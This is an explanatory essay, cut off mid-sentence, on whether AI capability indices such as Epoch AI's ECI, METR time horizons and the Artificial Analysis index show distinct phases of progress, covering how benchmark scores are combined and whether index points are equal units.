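# Do AI capability indices show distinct phases of progress?

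## The claim of three model generations

An AI capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI systems, into one score, so that analysts can compare models released years apart. One example is the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The scores of frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than any other model when they came out, have risen considerably. Some analysts see distinct phases in this rise and link them to three generations of language models: instruction-tuned, reasoning and agentic. Others see one smooth trend obscured by noise.

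The difference matters most to forecasters. Someone who sees a smooth trend extends the line, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, does this. On its original scale, frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, and the extended line reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The paper calls this forecast naive. It also tests the same method as of September 2024, which gives a line slightly too low for the following year, when every model that moved the frontier was a reasoning model.

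Someone who sees phases expects the next change of method to reset the trend, and expects a slowdown if no such change arrives. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put this view into an equation. Their data are time horizons from the evaluator METR: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They write the horizon of a model released at date *t* as

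horizon = γ₁ · b(*t*) · (1 + γ₂ · r(*t*))

where b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability that reasoning adds (zero for a model without it), and the two γ terms are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then flatten. Because the parts multiply, a reasoning curve that takes off as the base curve flattens can keep the product growing almost exponentially. Their fit puts the steepest point of the base curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. After that the product levels off, unless a new breakthrough starts a third curve. Their projection and METR's exponential stay close until about July 2026 and then separate.

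That fit uses only fifteen models, and Ge and colleagues evaluated it on the same data they used to make it. They present it as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as a rigorous forecast. Results on other tests did not look like a plateau in July 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% that month on ARC-AGI-3, a test of novel reasoning on which the previous record was 7.8%. One benchmark cannot refute a model of time horizons. But the equation shows that anyone who believes in phases needs some view of when the next method will come.

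### Pretraining and what came after it

All three generations begin with pretraining. Developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, but it did not reliably do what users asked.

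Post-training then refines the base model. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A good part of the difference between the generations is in which outputs the developer rewards.

An instruction-tuned model has learned to follow requests. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's judgements of its own answers. The usual example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. This training could matter more than a model's size. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) points out that human evaluators preferred InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to GPT-3 at following instructions, although InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and GPT-3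 had 175 billion.

A reasoning model has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. Its reward in training can come from checking the answer, since a computer can verify a sum or run a program. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which takes inference compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest US high-school students, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. The preview released to users solved about 45%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so the size of the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 partly reflects how much of each OpenAI used before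 the release.

An agentic model has learned to carry out long, multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025 alongside the coding tool Claude Code, can represent this generation. In Kaliaperumal's timeline, it resolves 72.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, up from 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. An agent also includes scaffolding, the software outside the model that gives it memory and tools and lets it plan. Scaffolding complicates any claim about a generation of models, because better scaffolding can make an old model more capable.

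The generations overlap in other ways too, since reasoning models also follow instructions and agentic models also reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sorts models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups but acknowledges that the division is not clean. Within a few months, developers used more inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had their models write out reasoning, but these three changes did not apply to exactly the same models.

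### Where writers draw the lines

The fullest case for agents as a separate stage comes from labour economics. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) distinguishes four stages by what AI can and cannot do: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Chatbots draft text and code but lose coherence after a few steps of reasoning. Reasoning models handle ten steps or more, but a person must still frame the task and direct the work. Agents plan and carry out the work themselves, for hours or days. The paper gives each of the three later stages a release date and a date of wide use at work, and the gap between them can be long. It dates the release of agents to May 2025 and their wide use at work to January 2026.

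Dominski and colleagues then had three language models rate how far AI at each stage could do the tasks of nearly 900 occupations. Average exposure rose from about 12 on a 100-point scale to 27, 36 and then 45. The models based their ratings on a written description of each stage, so these increases are not measured jumps in capability. The procedure also did not allow a rating to fall from one stage to the next. Because each stage had only one description, gradual progress would have produced the same separate steps.

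Baciak and colleagues borrow their scheme from evolutionary biology, where "punctuated equilibrium" means long periods of little change broken by rapid change. They divide the period since 2017 into four epochs and put reasoning and agents together in the latest. Kaliaperumal also groups reasoning with agents. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) dates the start of one epoch to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and another to April 2024. At that time, several laboratories were competing, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input, were spreading.

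| Scheme | Stages and when they begin | Where agents belong |
|---|---|---|
| Dominski and colleagues | Earlier machine learning; chatbots (Nov 2022); reasoning models (Sept 2024); agents (May 2025) | A stage of their own |
| Baciak and colleagues | First transformers (2017); diversification after GPT-3 (June 2020); mass adoption (Nov 2022); reasoning and agents (Sept 2024) | With reasoning |
| Kaliaperumal | Text-reading models such as BERT (2018); GPT-3 and prompting (2020); instruction following (2022); reasoning and agents (2024) | With reasoning |
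| Krakauer | Early scaling (Feb 2019); large dense models (March 2023); competition and mixture-of-experts (April 2024); chain of thought and inference compute (Sept 2024) | Not in the definition |

All four schemes place a boundary at o1, though Kaliaperumal dates the model to December 2024, when the full version followed the preview. They differ on nearly everything else, and only one includes the third generation as a separate stage.

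These writers based their stages on how developers trained the models, what the models could do, or who was using them, rather than on an index. A benchmark score contains none of that information, so whether scores change pace at the same dates is a separate empirical question. So far, the answer depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, and a smaller one in METR's time horizons to October 2024, one month after the release. Baciak and colleagues cite the April acceleration as independent support for their theory, but it falls in the middle of their third epoch. It coincides with one of Krakauer's borders, but this is weak support for Krakauer's scheme, because the field has had so many notable events in a few years that some border will lie close to any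 change in pace.

Baciak and colleagues also formally define a transition as a sudden shift in which AI systems people deploy and where. They say that ChatGPT was not primarily a technical advance. Because their definition does not involve capability, their epoch would still hold even if the index showed no change in November 2022.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that there are sharp divisions between model generations. It traces progress through a single quantity, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text held back from training. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since dropped below 0.8. The essay argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later methods mostly draw them out. For example, GPT-4 could already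 make good use of a chain of thought, which prompted OpenAI to train for it. This suggests that reasoning was not wholly new. It does not imply that benchmark scores will rise smoothly, because the essay also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

### Four things "phase" could mean

People who say that progress has entered a new phase may be describing different patterns. Suppose an index stands at 100 and the frontier gains 10 points a year. The invented series below show how four kinds of change would affect the index.

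| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 120 | 138 | 148 | 158 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 138 | 156 | 174 |
| Steady curvature | 100 | 110 | 122 | 136 | 152 | 170 |
| Change in abilities: index | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Change in abilities: knowledge tests | 100 | 114 | 128 | 132 | 136 | 140 |
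| Change in abilities: coding tests | 100 | 106 | 112 | 128 | 144 | 160 |

A level shift is a one-off jump that doesn't change the later rate of progress. Here, a new method adds 8 points in year 4, and the frontier then goes back to gaining 10 points a year. A slope change is a lasting change in the number of points gained per year, here from 10 to 18. The breakpoint is the date at which an analyst lets the fitted trend bend, here year 3. The slope ratio is the rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, here 1.8. Under steady curvature, the yearly gain grows a little every year (10, 12, 14, 16, 18), so no single date marks a change in the trend. In the last pattern, the index follows a straight line while the progress it measures shifts from knowledge to coding.

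The level shift and the slope change are identical through year 4, so an analyst who sees the jump to 138 needs at least another year of models to tell which one has begun. The slope change and the curve are even harder to tell apart, because they never differ by more than 4 points over the six years. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about 7 points wide, from about 151.5 to 158.4. By year 10, however, the level shift would reach 198 points, the slope change 246 and the curve 262, compared with 190 for the unbroken line.

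Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to real capability data, and seven of them match one or more of these patterns. The eighth is a straight line. Of the seven, one is a straight line that bends at a breakpoint. Another fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows the level and the slope to change at once. The other five (logarithmic, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic) curve steadily. The separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures Epoch AI tried, including the ECI, but on any single measure several of the steady curves also did well.

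None of the eight can detect a change in which abilities improve, because each uses one number per model. Krakauer looked for such a change with principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of test scores that best accounts for the differences between models. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, that combination accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 on. If the result holds, a model's score on one test became a poorer guide to its scores on the others once reasoning models arrived. But the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the finding as provisional. OpenAI had also remarked in September 2024 that the best models did too well on two of the four benchmarks, the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, for the scores to tell them apart. When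 few real differences remain on a test, the variation in scores is largely noise, which does not correlate across tests and so could have contributed to the lower figure.

A more direct approach is to give each model several scores. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the ECI into separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. By its estimates, frontier models have passed every human comparison group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities in the summer of 2026.

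## How benchmark scores become one number

A benchmark can rank models only while its questions are neither too hard nor too easy for them. The leading models often score close to zero on a new test, and a clearly better model might too. Later, the best models get nearly everything right, and the test no longer separates them. Researchers call this saturation, and Epoch AI finds that it tends to happen within one to three years.

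Epoch AI's data on three mathematics tests show that each covers only a small part of the trend. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates the AIME exam, and FrontierMath is far harder than either.

| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Feb 2023 | 11% | no score | no score |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | no score |
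| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 91% | 7% | no score |
| o1-mini (high) | Sept 2024 | no score | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Aug 2025 | no score | 91% | 27% |

Progress appears to stop in March 2023 if it is measured only by GSM8K, but the mock AIME alone shows almost no progress until the summer of 2024 and then a jump in September. Reasoning training probably explains much of that jump. But the mock AIME was too hard to register most of the earlier progress, so even gradual improvement would have looked abrupt.

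One remedy would be a test with a very wide range of difficulty, but such tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's suite, and timing two people on every task, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. The cheaper remedy is to combine existing short-lived tests.

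### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Ho and colleagues do this with a formula close to item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Each model *m* has a capability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope controls how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's capability must rise by about 35 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models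 near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but is less useful for comparing models across a wider range.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusted all the values at once to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on large values.

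Many different scales fit the formula equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. They gave the program no release dates or training compute figures, so any bend in the resulting trend must come from the scores and the choice of tests.

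Here is how the method can compare two models that share only one benchmark. The scores are invented.

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 27% | not taken |
| Newer model | not taken | 88% | 27% |

Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, where s is the score. The middle test sets the scale, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The older model's 27% on that test then gives it a capability of about −1, and the newer model's 88% gives it about 2, so they are 3 units apart. If the other two tests also have a slope of 1, the easy test has a difficulty of −2 and the hard test a difficulty of 3. The formula then predicts the two missing scores as about 2% for the older model on the hard test and 98% for the newer model on the easy one.

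The whole gap of 3 units comes from the middle test. If the newer model had scored 95% there instead of 88%, the gap would be 3.9. Two models are too few to determine the slopes, since the older model's 73% fits a difficulty of −1.5 and a slope of 2 just as well. Real fits use many other models scored on overlapping sets of tests, and Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three results or fewer.

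The fitted formula explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also refitted it 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the main estimate. But 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the choice of benchmarks alone can change the estimated rate by about a fifth in either direction.

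They also checked whether developers had inflated the scale by training for well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on tests whose results the big laboratories publish than on other tests. That is less than three months of progress at the estimated rate, and randomly splitting the tests often produced differences as large.

The method gives each benchmark equal weight, however many questions it has, and more data will not fix this weakness. Splitting one test into two similar halves would double its influence on the fit.

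### From the formula to the public index

The ECI applies the same formula to a larger, growing set of data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The results come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and, for older benchmarks, the developers.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that 0% is what guessing would earn and 100% is the highest score achievable given a test's known errors. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a raw score of 25% becomes 0%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a raw score of 27% on those tiers becomes about 47%. If a model has run at several levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses its best score on each test.

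A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after this rescaling to be included in the index. If it has them, its scores outside that range count too. Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023, including GPT-3, because too few results exist for them. The index therefore covers very little of the period before ChatGPT.

Epoch AI estimates a model's capability from whatever scores are available and does not fill in missing ones. This works well if the choice of tests is unrelated to how the model would have done on the others, but sometimes the two are related. An earlier fit, which scored each level of effort separately, gave GPT-5 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high effort, although the high setting did better on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath. The two settings probably had results on different sets of tests. Developers may also publish only flattering results, and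 Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are good or bad.

The last step rescales the scores linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two models were 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points, and a rate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year. The values 130 and 150 are arbitrary, and choosing them does not determine whether a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

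Epoch AI has used two methods to measure uncertainty. In the earlier one, a bootstrap, it fitted the formula many times, each time to a new set of results drawn at random from the observed ones, so that some results appeared more than once and others not at all. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting estimates gave a 90% interval. Epoch AI published such intervals for the expected benchmark score at each ECI level.

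The current method is Bayesian. It starts by allowing a very wide range of values for every capability and difficulty, then works out which combinations are plausible given the scores. The published ECI is the average over those combinations, and the 90% interval again runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit also estimates a noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks count for less.

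Epoch AI rescales every plausible combination so that the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score exactly 130 and 150. These two therefore have no intervals, and their uncertainty appears in the other models' intervals instead, because those describe a position relative to the reference models. If GPT-5's results happen to overstate its ability, many scores will be off in the same direction, and an analyst who treats the models' errors as independent will be too confident about the trend.

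The intervals are also calculated as if the formula were correct. They don't reflect how poorly one number describes a model that is very good at code and weak at vision.

### Why old scores change

Since Epoch AI estimates everything jointly, a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. The main analysis in Ho and colleagues' paper starts in 2023, but they also ran one that included about 100 older results from earlier models. Adding these lowered GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61 and o3 from 2.51 to 2.48, and raised GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62. The distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by about 6%, from 1.05 units to 0.99.

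In the invented example above, suppose both models also take a fourth test, with a slope of 1, and the newer model comes out only 2 units ahead. The fitted gap between them must then fall between 2 and 3, so at least one model's score changes, and the estimated difficulties of the easy and hard tests change too.

New benchmarks are a particular source of revisions. At first, hardly any model does well on them, so most results lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a large difference in difficulty barely changes the predicted score. Ho and colleagues think this makes their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks too high. The estimates can shift when better models produce scores on the steep part of the curve.

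Scores can also change because the scale fixes the gap between two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 20 points. If new results put GPT-5 10% further ahead on the underlying scale, the gap stays at 20 points, so every other gap shrinks and a model at 160 drops to about 157. This kind of change multiplies all rates of progress by the same factor, so the slope ratio stays the same. A revision that affects models from one period more than models from another can change the ratio, and can create or remove an apparent breakpoint. Scores calculated on different dates therefore do not belong in the same trend line.

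### Task length as the scale

METR avoids this dependence between models by measuring a task's difficulty by how long skilled humans take to do it. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long a person would need, not how long the model works.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* introduced the measure with 170 tasks. By March 2026, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite had about 230, most of them private, from one second to over 20 hours in length. Each model tries each task about eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

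P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula looks like the ECI's, with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty. But t is known before any model takes the test, and the steepness varies by model rather than by benchmark.

With a horizon of 12 hours and a steepness of 0.6, the predicted success rate is 50% on 12-hour tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.

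Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the weight of a single task rather than 16 times. METR calculates confidence intervals with a three-level bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. The resulting range often runs from half the estimate to double it.

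METR fits each model separately, so a new release cannot change the horizon of an old one, but a change in method can affect some models more than others. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation included a mistaken penalty that made the curves too shallow. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less, which slightly flattened the trend. The move to a new set of tasks in January 2026 had less effect. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

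The human times are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length. Where nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

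Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran most models with the same scaffold but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. That change could account for a small part of any jump at that point.

The time horizon and the ECI tend to agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. However, METR's results are no longer a fully independent check on the current ECI, because Epoch AI now includes them as one of its 59 benchmarks.

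### An average over a changing set of tests

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is much simpler. It is a weighted average of test scores, and the company picks both the tests and the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists version 5.0.1, from November 2026, as the current one. That version has nine tests in four equal categories.

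| Category | Tests and their weight in the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, office workflows across several apps (5%); GDP.pdf, long professional documents (5%) |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific command-line tasks (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
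| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy and avoidance of made-up answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, difficult questions from many fields (10%) |

Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their average is 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0.

Artificial Analysis runs every model on every test under the same conditions, so it avoids most of the ECI's trouble with missing scores. Saturation is a harder problem, because averaging scores doesn't correct for a test that has become too easy. The company therefore replaces saturated tests, and for this reason removed the instruction-following test IFBench in June 2026 and the science test GPQA Diamond in September. Version 5.0, released in October, kept none of the nine tests from June's version 4.1 unchanged.

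Each replacement of a test changes the index's scale. Suppose a saturated test has a weight of 6%, as GPQA did in June, and a model scores 95% on it but 20% on the test that replaces it. The model's index falls by 4.5 points even though the model is no worse than before. The ECI would rate the new test as more difficult and leave the model's score roughly the same.

Even a minor update can change scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading models and updated one dataset, and scores rose slightly. The top score after the update was 63, up from 60 in Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.1 (2026) two months earlier, so some of the three-point rise may not be progress. The index is useful for comparing models within a version, but a line through the leading scores of successive versions would include steps caused by the company's revisions to the index.

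### When only one skill improves

Suppose a new training method makes models much better at coding and at nothing else. In the Artificial Analysis index, the weights determine how much the total rises. A gain of 20 percentage points on each of the two coding tests adds 5 points, while the same gain on FrontierCode alone adds 3. A gain in a skill that none of the nine tests requires adds nothing.

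The ECI also dilutes the improvement, by an amount that depends on the data. Suppose a model performs like a model with an ECI of 150 on eight tests and like one with an ECI of 160 on two coding tests. If all ten tests were equally informative, its ECI would be about 152, but tests rarely are. If the tests are equally noisy and the model scores around 50% on each, a test's influence grows with the square of its slope, so a test as steep as ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as one like WeirdML. A test on which the model already scores 98% has little influence.

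The index also depends on the mix of tests. If evaluators try the new model mostly on coding tasks, a narrow gain will show up in the index as a broad one. If nearly all later models share the improvement, the fit can account for part of it by lowering the estimated difficulty of the coding tests, which hides some of the jump. Anthropic's internal AECI, which adds the company's own benchmarks, also depends on the choice of tests.

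A single number can't capture all of a model's strengths and weaknesses, so the benchmark scores it predicts can differ from the actual ones. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which make it easier to see when models improve mainly in one area.

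Time horizons can magnify a narrow gain, because METR has few long tasks and each one has a large effect on a strong model's estimate. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on the full suite. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, its horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of this nearly five-hour difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks that reward optimisation. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from 50% or less to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the improvement is real.

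Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

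## Whether a point on the index is a fixed amount of capability

A claim that progress has sped up only makes sense on a scale whose units stay the same size. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. Gregory Lewis's August 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, rejects both claims. If Lewis is right, the same models can show a new phase on one scale and a straight line on another, and the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

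### The argument against equal units

Lewis begins by explaining that to say AI improved more this year than last, an analyst needs an interval scale, on which every step is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. To say that AI became twice as capable, the analyst also needs a true zero. The ECI has no true zero, so its scores can't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main dispute is over whether the ECI is an interval scale.

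A test score is evidence of how well someone answers questions of that kind, which is in turn evidence of the ability people care about. A higher score usually indicates more ability. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be silly to call the first pupil 50% better. Scores show how much better someone is only if both inferences are nearly exact. This is true of sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional, but it is rare for anything as broad as skill at football, or intelligence.

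Lewis then argues that every current measure of AI fails at one step or the other. Elo ratings, which chess players use, do well at the first. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has about a 64% chance of winning, whether the opponent is a beginner or a master. But Elo ratings measure success against opponents, and most useful work has no opponent. The choice of scale also matters. As a commenter on *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* points out, Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning. A player whose odds against a fixed opponent double every year gains about 120 Elo points a year, so the same progress is exponential in odds and linear in Elo.

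The size of an ECI point depends on the logistic curve that links capability to benchmark scores. If a model family rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the first gain is 0.85 units on the logistic curve and the second is 1.35. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two gains would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and Lewis notes that the two fit the data almost equally well, with the logistic curve explaining 86.4% of the variation in scores and the cut-off line 86.8%. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem because the choice of shape mostly affects the gaps between neighbouring models rather than the overall pattern.

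The bigger problem is the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, only shifted or stretched. Researchers who drop that assumption are left with something like Mokken scaling, which can rank models but cannot measure the gaps between them. They could instead use only benchmarks with identical slopes, as a Rasch model requires. A point would then be a fixed change in the odds of success on every test. That would be a real unit of performance on benchmark questions, but how that performance relates to capability would be as uncertain as before.

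METR's time horizon has a natural unit, the minute, and a true zero, but treating minutes as a measure of capability gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon about two and a half times as long as that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, so this one update would count as a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so that equal steps in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, while Opus 4.5 is about eight doublings above a horizon of one minute.

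Three ways of comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 give the same order but very different sizes for the steps between them. Many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues found that the later step was possibly twice as large as the earlier one on their capability scores, but warned that data on the older models were sparse. Lewis estimated that the later step was about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon.

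Lewis concludes that claims about acceleration depend partly on the chosen scale, and recommends asking narrower questions and using economic indicators. One reader replied that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's description of the ECI. Another wrote that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, since linear gains on one are exponential gains on the other. Lewis says much the same about the two charts, but infers that there is no reason to treat either as the right one.

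### The case for the logistic scale

A third commenter questioned the comparison with temperature. Two thermometers that rely on different physical effects can both look linear and still agree only at the two points where their makers calibrated them to match. Even on the Kelvin scale, cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. The commenter advised judging a scale by whether it predicts the outcomes people need it to predict.

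The logistic scale does reasonably well by that standard. Ho and colleagues chose it because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability in the middle of a benchmark's range and flatten at both ends, and because benchmark scores generally follow such a curve over time and as training compute grows. The scale also gives a point a definite meaning. On a test with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2, wherever the model starts. A model at 31% would move to 50%, then 69%, then 83%. Such a prediction could prove wrong, and chess statisticians replaced an earlier curve with the logistic one because it predicted too few upsets. Lewis replies that AI benchmark results near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a similar test.

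Further support comes from data not used in the fit. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Their estimates imply that a tenfold increase in compute added 0.41 units in the first LLaMA family, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. The lower figure for LLaMA 3.1 could mean that extra compute added less capability in that family, or that a unit represents more capability in the range where those models score. With only about four models per family, we can't tell which.

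All this makes the logistic scale a sensible convention, and several other things behave simply on it. But it doesn't show that the units are equal in any deeper sense, because using the logarithm of compute is also a choice. The same models would show steeply diminishing returns if they were plotted against compute itself.

A scale may be able to do more than rank things even if its units are not equal. The philosopher Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the usual division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse and restricts research too much. Lewis similarly accepts that people can tell that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, although democracy has no unit. Someone could likewise reasonably believe that one advance in AI was bigger than another, but supporting a slope ratio of 1.8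 takes much more than that kind of comparison.

### Straightening a bent trend

Here is how a change of scale can hide a change of slope. Take the earlier invented slope change, from 10 to 18 points a year after year 3, and suppose that a new type of model caused it. Developers also keep releasing models of the older type, which go on gaining 10 points a year. Now replace every score *x* with

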